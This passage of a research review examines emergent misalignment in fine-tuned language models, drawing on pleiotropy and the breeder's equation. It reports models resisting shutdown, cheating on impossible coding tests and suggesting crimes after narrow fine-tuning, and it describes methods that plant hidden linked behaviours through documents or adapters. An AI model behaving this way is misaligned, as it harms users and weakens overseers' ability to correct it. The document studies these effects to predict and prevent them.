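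In one of their experiments, pushing the 7-billion-parameter model away from the persona throughout its training on bad medical advice raised misalignment from 24% to 50%, the opposite of what would happen if the persona worked like a simple dial. They suggest that training compensated by moving the model further toward the persona. Overall, the evidence favours a family of partly related personas over one general evil persona.

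### Features that share directions

The other mechanism needs no persona, only crowding. Superposition means that a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions. The feature directions then cannot all be perpendicular. If m directions of length 1 share a space of w dimensions, the average squared overlap between pairs is at least

(m − w)/(w(m − 1))

The simplest case is three features in a plane. When they are spaced as far apart as possible, the angle between any two is 120 degrees. The cosine of that angle is −0.5, and the formula gives its square, 0.25.

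Amplifying one feature also changes any feature that overlaps with it. If a feature for insecure code has a cosine of 0.3 with one for deception, turning up the insecure-code feature by 2 units raises deception by 0.6, even though no training example rewarded deception. A feature with a cosine of 0.01 with the insecure-code feature rises by only 0.02.

Kassem and colleagues name superposition as one reason the side effects of fine-tuning are hard to predict. Minegishi and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to emergent misalignment in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*. According to Drake and Eberstadt's summary, the closeness of features predicts whether emergent misalignment appears.

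Crowding alone cannot explain why the side effects are consistently bad. With 100,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the minimum typical overlap is about the same as for random directions, and the formula does not tie the sign of an overlap to the features' meanings. Strengthening the feature for insecure code would slightly raise some features and lower others, affecting thousands in total, including many with no moral content. To produce misalignment, the features for harmful behaviours have to lie near each other, presumably because they occur together in the training text.

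Accidental overlaps, and the side effects they cause, should shrink as models get wider, but overlaps that reflect meaning may not shrink, just as shared directions keep their effect at any width in the theorem on small edits. Domingues and colleagues tested two pairs of related models, and their results fit this prediction. The larger Gemma-3 and Qwen3 models lost less coherence than the smaller ones, especially in the Qwen3 pair, while misalignment hardly differed with size. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from two pairs, with each model trained once per dataset.

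Weak superposition could also make small models immune to some side effects. Liu and colleagues use the term for models that leave out rarer features, whereas a model in strong superposition represents every feature with some overlap. If a small model never learned a persona, training cannot amplify it. This may matter little in practice, because Liu and colleagues found that language models' losses fall with width roughly as strong superposition predicts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the fitted exponent as 0.91, close to the predicted 1, but notes that overlap was measured in the models' output layer, which does not show what happens in the rest of the network.

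### How far the effect spreads

Critics object that the misalignment is less broad than it seems, because much of it appears on questions that resemble the training data. The datasets with the strongest effects consist of requests for advice, as do many of the test questions. Li and colleagues tested this objection by rewriting the same content as code. In one medical example, the assistant wrongly tells a user that starting a new exercise routine rules out donating blood. The rewritten version puts the same false rule in a computer function. Training on the code versions produced about half as much misalignment on average.

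Li and colleagues also found that they could predict where the effect would appear. Before any fine-tuning, they recorded the original model's activations on 822 test prompts and measured each prompt's distance from the average of the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the models gave more malicious answers to prompts closer to the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. That figure is somewhat generous because they grouped the prompts into bins and reported the layer with the best result. Models instructed to act evil showed no consistent pattern, which Li and colleagues take as evidence against a general evil persona.

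How far misalignment spreads seems to depend more on the kind of request than on its subject. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, built training sets that crossed three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing). Misalignment spread easily between subjects but less easily between tasks, except between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both tell the user what to do. Some of the difference comes from the test prompts, since a request to summarize a passage about mathematics leaves little room for a coherent but harmful answer.

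To separate these causes, they trained a small model from scratch on artificial sequences in which every task has two valid answers. They trained it to give one answer everywhere, then retrained it to give the other on one task in one subject. The new answer again spread more readily across subjects than across tasks, even though neither answer was harmful.

Even if the objection holds, a change that spreads to other subjects is already a large side effect. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested bank robbery and counterfeiting when asked for ways to make money quickly. The training data and the test answer were both advice, but a developer who tested only car questions would have missed this behavior. About half the effect also remained when the format changed. Domingues and colleagues excluded test items on the same subject as the training data and still found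 large increases, while models trained on good answers to the same prompts changed very little.

The objection does hold against the word "broadly" when that word rests on a single rate from eight questions. After training on insecure code, the eight models in Domingues and colleagues' study had an average misalignment rate of zero on Betley's eight questions, but discrimination rose by an average of 0.18 on the study's own scale.

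### Random damage or correlated traits

In Fisher's model, mutations push traits up or down at random, and any push harms a trait that is already at its best. A general rise in bad behaviour could therefore still be random damage. But training on secure code or good medical advice changes the weights in a similar way and causes almost no misalignment, which is evidence against this explanation. Random damage also should not disappear after training on 120 examples of secure code, as the misalignment did. Finally, random damage should harm abilities as well as values, but average capability changed by less than two points in six of the eight models that Domingues and colleagues tested.

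Fisher's model describes the loss of coherence better. Coherence fell in every language model, and the size of the fall did not consistently follow the rise in misalignment. Qwen3-8B, for example, lost the most coherence but was only moderately misaligned.

For directed change, breeders use a different tool. The multivariate breeder's equation predicts how the average values of several traits respond to one generation of selection:

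Δz = Gβ

Here β lists how strongly selection favours each trait, and G is the genetic covariance matrix, which shows how much the traits vary together because of shared genes. Suppose selection acts only on muscle, with a strength of 1, and muscle has a genetic variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.3 with birth weight. Muscle then rises by 1 and birth weight by 0.3. The covariances therefore predict the direction in which unselected traits change, and a trait that has no covariance with muscle does not change.

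Applying this to fine-tuning is an inference, but the same mathematics applies for a small training step. As in the comparison with antibiotic resistance, the change in each behaviour depends on the product of its gradient and the target behaviour's gradient, and these products correspond to G. Emergent misalignment would then be a correlated response, caused by large positive products between the gradient for writing insecure code and those for other harmful acts.

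Li and colleagues' finding supports this reading, since covariance is useful only if researchers can measure it before selection and use it to predict the response. Li and colleagues measured distances between activations, not products of gradients, but those distances predicted which prompts would draw malicious answers.

Covariance also allows traits to move together only partly. Across the 104 models that Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned, the single rate from Betley's eight questions left 40.5% of the variation in the eight behaviours unexplained. It predicted hostility to humans well and deception poorly. Schreiber and Goldstein found that only 5 of 15 affected runs showed both general misalignment and a loss of truthfulness. A covariance matrix can represent one strong common tendency along with several weaker ones, which a single persona cannot.

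However, the covariances depend on the fine-tuning method and change during training. LoRA allows updates only in some directions, so only the parts of the gradients that lie in those directions affect the update. Two behaviours can therefore be linked under LoRA and nearly independent under full fine-tuning, as insecure code and malice seem to be in Drake and Eberstadt's model. If the covariances stayed constant during training, misalignment should have grown in step with coding skill from the start, but in DeepSeek-V3.1 it appeared only after the model had learned most of the task. Breeders face a milder version of this problem, because selection gradually changes G.

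The equation includes neither the number of weights nor the number of traits. A larger model could have stronger or weaker links between insecure code and malice, depending on what it learned in pretraining. This may be why the results on size disagree. Li and colleagues worked almost entirely with models of 27 to 32 billion parameters, so they could not compare these links across sizes.

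## Making and breaking links between traits by training

Evolution changes the links between an organism's traits, making pleiotropy more or less modular. If the links between a language model's behaviours come from its earlier training, further training should be able to add or remove them. Experiments in 2026 did both without changing the number of parameters.

### Linking two behaviours with documents

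Hahm and colleagues invented three characters with two behaviours each. Ducky explains science like a rubber duck and urges people to give up their human friends. Acaciawl loves owls and acacia trees. Quanquer is an alien that studies quantum mechanics to conquer humanity. For each character, a language model wrote 1,000 documents, including encyclopedia entries, news articles and extracts from novels. The researchers mixed these with an equal amount of web text and trained Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B on the mixture by ordinary next-token prediction. They then fine-tuned each model with LoRA on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only one of the character's behaviours, such as explaining science like a duck.

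Neither training on the documents alone nor fine-tuning alone produced the character's other behaviour in 100 test answers. When the fine-tuning followed the documents, the other behaviour appeared in 23% to 93% of answers, depending on the character and the model. For example, after training on the documents, models fine-tuned only to talk like a duck began urging users to let their friendships go.

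The link was fairly specific. When the team fine-tuned the document-trained Qwen model on a similar behaviour that the documents did not describe, such as a love of cats or an interest in chemistry, the linked behaviour appeared in at most 10% of answers, compared with at least 49% after fine-tuning on the behaviour they described. This result is partly built into the Acaciawl documents, because the instructions for writing them included the rule that anyone who prefers an animal other than the owl also prefers a tree other than the acacia. The other two characters had no such rule. Real training data seldom describes one character in half of its text, and Hahm and colleagues leave open whether links form this way in realistic pretraining.

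Links can also form a chain. The researchers added documents that paired each character's second behaviour with a third, without mentioning the first. Ducky's third behaviour was recommending whisky as a birthday present for classmates. Fine-tuning on the first behaviour then brought out the third in 100% of answers for Acaciawl, 71% for Quanquer and 64% for Ducky.

The breeder's equation allows this result but does not predict it, because two traits that each have a correlation of 0.5 with a third can have any correlation with each other from −0.5 to 1. A persona explains the chain more easily, because a model that takes on a character who discourages friendships would also take on that character's other habits.

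The equation predicts that links work in both directions, because a covariance matrix is symmetric. Fine-tuning on the second behaviour brought out the first in 100% of answers for Acaciawl and 97% for Quanquer, but in none for Ducky. Hahm and colleagues suggest that Ducky's ordinary-prose training answers about friendship may have taught the model not to talk like a duck.

Overlapping features do not seem to explain the links either. The team found the direction in the model's activations that corresponded to each behaviour. Adding the first behaviour's direction produced the second behaviour in 60% to 90% of answers, depending on the character. The team then removed the part of that direction that overlapped with the second behaviour's direction. The second behaviour still appeared in 60% to 80% of answers, although it should have disappeared if overlap were the whole cause. These figures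 are the best results from a search over many layers and strengths, with ten answers per setting, so they overstate the typical effect.

### Training the model beneath an adapter

An independent researcher created links more directly. The researcher first trained a LoRA adapter that made Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct write in capital letters, then froze the adapter and trained the model's own weights on two alternating kinds of batch. The model learned to answer as an owl lover when the adapter was attached and normally when it was detached. The finished model behaved normally by itself, but it expressed a love of owls when a newly trained adapter made it write in capitals.

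The same method can attach a trait to emergent misalignment. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the frozen adapter had been trained on harmful financial advice. Afterwards, new adapters trained on the same advice made the model name the owl as its favourite animal 91.7% of the time. Adapters trained on two other harmful datasets did so 64.2% and 74.2% of the time. The link must therefore depend partly on something the different kinds of misalignment share.

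A short calculation shows why this differs from ordinary fine-tuning. Let f(θ) be the model's outputs with weights θ, and let Δ be the change that an adapter makes to the weights. If the outputs were linear in the weights, the adapter's effect would be

f(θ + Δ) − f(θ) = JΔ

where J, the Jacobian, is the same for every θ. No amount of training beneath the adapter could then change what the adapter does. The method works because J depends on θ in a real network, so training can change how the model will respond to a later update. The theorem on small edits, by contrast, takes the Jacobians at the start of fine-tuning as given.

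The researcher also used the method in reverse, to weaken the link behind emergent misalignment. Each of five rounds began by training a new adapter on bad medical advice. The weights beneath it then learned to match the original model's answers to unrelated prompts, both with the adapter attached and without it. New adapters trained before and after the five rounds gave these rates of misaligned answers, in per cent:

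| Training data for the adapter | Same subject, before | Same subject, after | Other subjects, before | Other subjects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 56 | 46 | 26 | 11 |
| Financial advice | 90.3 | 91.9 | 50.9 | 26 |
| Sports advice | 89.5 | 90.8 | 21.5 | 8.9 |

The model still learned the narrow behaviour, but broad misalignment fell by about half or more, even for financial and sports advice, which the five rounds had not used. The target cost therefore fell in a model of fixed size. The result comes from one model, and the researcher did not test whether the procedure itself had side effects.

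Hahm and colleagues instead prevented a side effect by training the model, before fine-tuning, to assign lower probability to 1,000 examples of the linked behaviour. Fine-tuning then produced the target behaviour in at least 98% of answers and the linked behaviour in none. The earlier training may have suppressed the linked behaviour without breaking the link, and the method works only if developers already know which behaviour to suppress.

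### Favourable side effects

Links between behaviours can also help developers. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement-learning data with conversations that rewarded 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. They compared this model with one that received the same amount of training on the standard data alone. The model trained with the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of alignment, safety and health advice, and it scored an average of 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53. Thirty of the gains and three of the losses were statistically significant.

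Many of these tests measure honesty or caution, which the training rewarded, so it is debatable how many of the gains are side effects. A second run is easier to interpret because all its added conversations were about health. That model beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On a test of cheating at impossible coding tasks, where a higher score means less cheating, its score rose from 0.136 to 0.400. But honesty about medicine and honesty about code may be a single trait, a possibility that Jagadeesh and colleagues include in their hypothesis.

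The reward mattered more than the conversations used in training. Rewarding general helpfulness on the same conversations did not significantly improve scores on any of ten representative tests, while rewarding the beneficial traits improved scores on seven. The comparison model scored very poorly on the cheating test, which left room for improvement, as was also the case with the gains from RLHF.

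Jagadeesh and colleagues compared 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment tests and found an average rank correlation of only 0.107 between tests. One common factor accounted for 28.2% of the variation, more than the 15% to 21% expected by chance. Alignment therefore seems to have a shared component, but most of the variation lies outside it. This pattern resembles a genetic covariance matrix with one moderately strong axis, though differences between finished models may not match the way traits change together during training.

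A less welcome side effect of the training was a rise in refusals, from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. Refusals do not explain most of the gains, because the new model still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests when the team counted only questions that both models had answered. There was no sign of an alignment tax, as accuracy on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, rose from 71.5% to 76.2%, and the score on a software engineering test from 23.4% to 30.5%.

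Some side effects change a model without making it better or worse. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained GPT-4.1 on economics questions with either left-leaning or right-leaning answers. Its views on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste shifted in the same political direction as the answers, while its general capabilities held up. The breeder's equation predicts that the direction of these shifts depends on the direction of training, because reversing the sign of selection on the target trait reverses the sign of every correlated response. Random damage would not reverse, because harm that depends on the square of a change is the same in both directions.

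### Resistance to harmful fine-tuning

Jagadeesh and colleagues also fine-tuned their model to give bad medical advice and compared it with a copy from before reinforcement learning. Scores on five tests fell by these amounts, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Test | Fall without reinforcement learning | Fall after beneficial-trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
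| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for model behaviour | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Like the model trained beneath adapters, this one learned most of the harmful target behaviour but showed much less misalignment elsewhere. Its HealthBench score and the copy's fell by nearly the same amount, so it is unlikely that the model simply resisted learning. The cause is uncertain because the copy had received no reinforcement learning, and Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that any long run of reinforcement learning might have had the same effect.

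Harmful instructions gave a fairer comparison, since both models had received the same amount of reinforcement learning. Telling the models to act as bad medical advisers lowered the comparison model's average score on five health tests by 0.251 and the beneficially trained model's by 0.119. Both responded about equally to an instruction to be a careful adviser, so the beneficially trained model had not just become less responsive to instructions.

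### Predicting side effects before training

Developers usually discover side effects after training, and sometimes after release. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* cites a dataset of business skills that made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest, an effect Anthropic found only after deployment. To study many such cases, its researchers at Transluce and Berkeley searched automatically for small datasets that look ordinary but bring out an unrelated behaviour.

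One of the four search methods imitates evolution. It starts with 200 written descriptions of possible datasets. A language model turns each description into sets of about 150 questions and answers, and the system fine-tunes Qwen3-1.7B on each set. A description scores well if its data look harmless and the fine-tuned model shows the target behaviour. In each of 40 generations, the method keeps the best descriptions and replaces the rest with slightly altered copies of successful ones.

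The four methods produced 9,119 candidates for eight target behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or encouraging drunk driving, and 6,575 passed a check by a stronger judge. This 72% pass rate measures how well the search worked, not how often ordinary data have side effects. After training on one dataset that passed, which consists of casual advice about cooking and homework, the model suggested setting up a bar in the back seat of a car for a night out with friends. Many of the effects are small. For example, after training on a dataset in the collection for threatening the user, the model made threats in only 3 of 96 answers.

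The team later produced something close to a pleiotropy count for training data. They retrained the model separately on 540 datasets and tested each resulting model for 18 behaviours. A behaviour counted as affected only if it rose well above its level in models trained on ordinary data. About a third of the datasets failed to reproduce their target effect. Of the rest, 96% also increased at least one other behaviour, and the average was four others. Three behaviours, including resisting shutdown, rose after training on more than half of all the datasets. Excluding these three, the average was 2.2.

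These numbers resemble the gene counts from yeast and mice, and they likewise exclude effects below the detection threshold. They also exclude decreases. The datasets came from a search for side effects, so they are not a random sample of possible updates.

To test whether people could predict the side effects, the team showed 64 of the datasets to machine-learning researchers, who chose from the eight target behaviours. In 63% of trials, the 21 researchers who passed an attention check named a behaviour that the dataset caused, compared with 50% for random guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 86% of trials. Much of its success came from answering "resisting shutdown", which two thirds of the datasets caused, but it also identified the intended behaviour 57% of the time, compared with 21% for the researchers and 12.5% for chance. The study included many datasets whose side effects other language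 models had predicted wrongly, so the side effects of ordinary data may be easier to predict.

Instructing a model to show the target behaviour and checking what else changes can help predict side effects, and it takes less compute than fine-tuning. When Hahm and colleagues told their document-trained Qwen model to love owls, be fascinated by quantum mechanics or talk like a duck, the linked behaviour appeared in 45% to 56% of answers on average. It never appeared in the model that had not seen the documents. But the method can miss links. In the experiment with capital letters, an instruction to write in capitals did not strongly bring out the love of owls, although a new adapter did. Instructions to be warm also poorly predicted the effect of warmth training on Llama-70B.

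### Training history and model size

The document experiment rules out any theory in which parameter count alone determines the extent of side effects. The same 9-billion-parameter model received the same fine-tuning data under the same settings, but the side effect appeared in either none of its answers or most of them, depending on which documents it had been trained on before. The documents changed G, the matrix of links between traits in the breeder's equation, but not the selection on the target. Fisher's formula has no term for a change in these links.

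Model size could still affect how easily links form. A larger model might need fewer documents to learn that two behaviours go together, or it might be better at distinguishing itself from the characters in those documents. Hahm and colleagues tested one size from each of two model families, which is too few to show whether size matters. The adapter experiments used models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, but for different tasks. Jagadeesh and colleagues do not state the size of their model.

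Of these studies, only *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* tested the same datasets across a range of model sizes. The team found the datasets with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, then used them to fine-tune Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion. In all five models, 72% of the datasets had the intended side effect. More than 90% worked in the Llama models and 82% in the largest Qwen model. Of the most surprising datasets, 53% worked in all five models, compared with 84% of the most predictable ones.

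The lower rate in the largest model might mean that size gives some protection, but some drop in larger models is expected because the search selected datasets that worked on a small one. The rates may also be too high at every size, because a dataset counted as working if the behaviour rose above the untrained model's level, and the team later found that ordinary data can cause such a rise for some behaviours. They counted the datasets that worked but did not compare the total side effects in small and large models.

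A better test would be to train models of several sizes on the same documents, fine-tune them until they show the target behaviour equally often, and compare how often the linked behaviour appears. Comparing released models cannot replace this test, because developers often train larger models on more or different text, so those models have different links between traits as well as more parameters.
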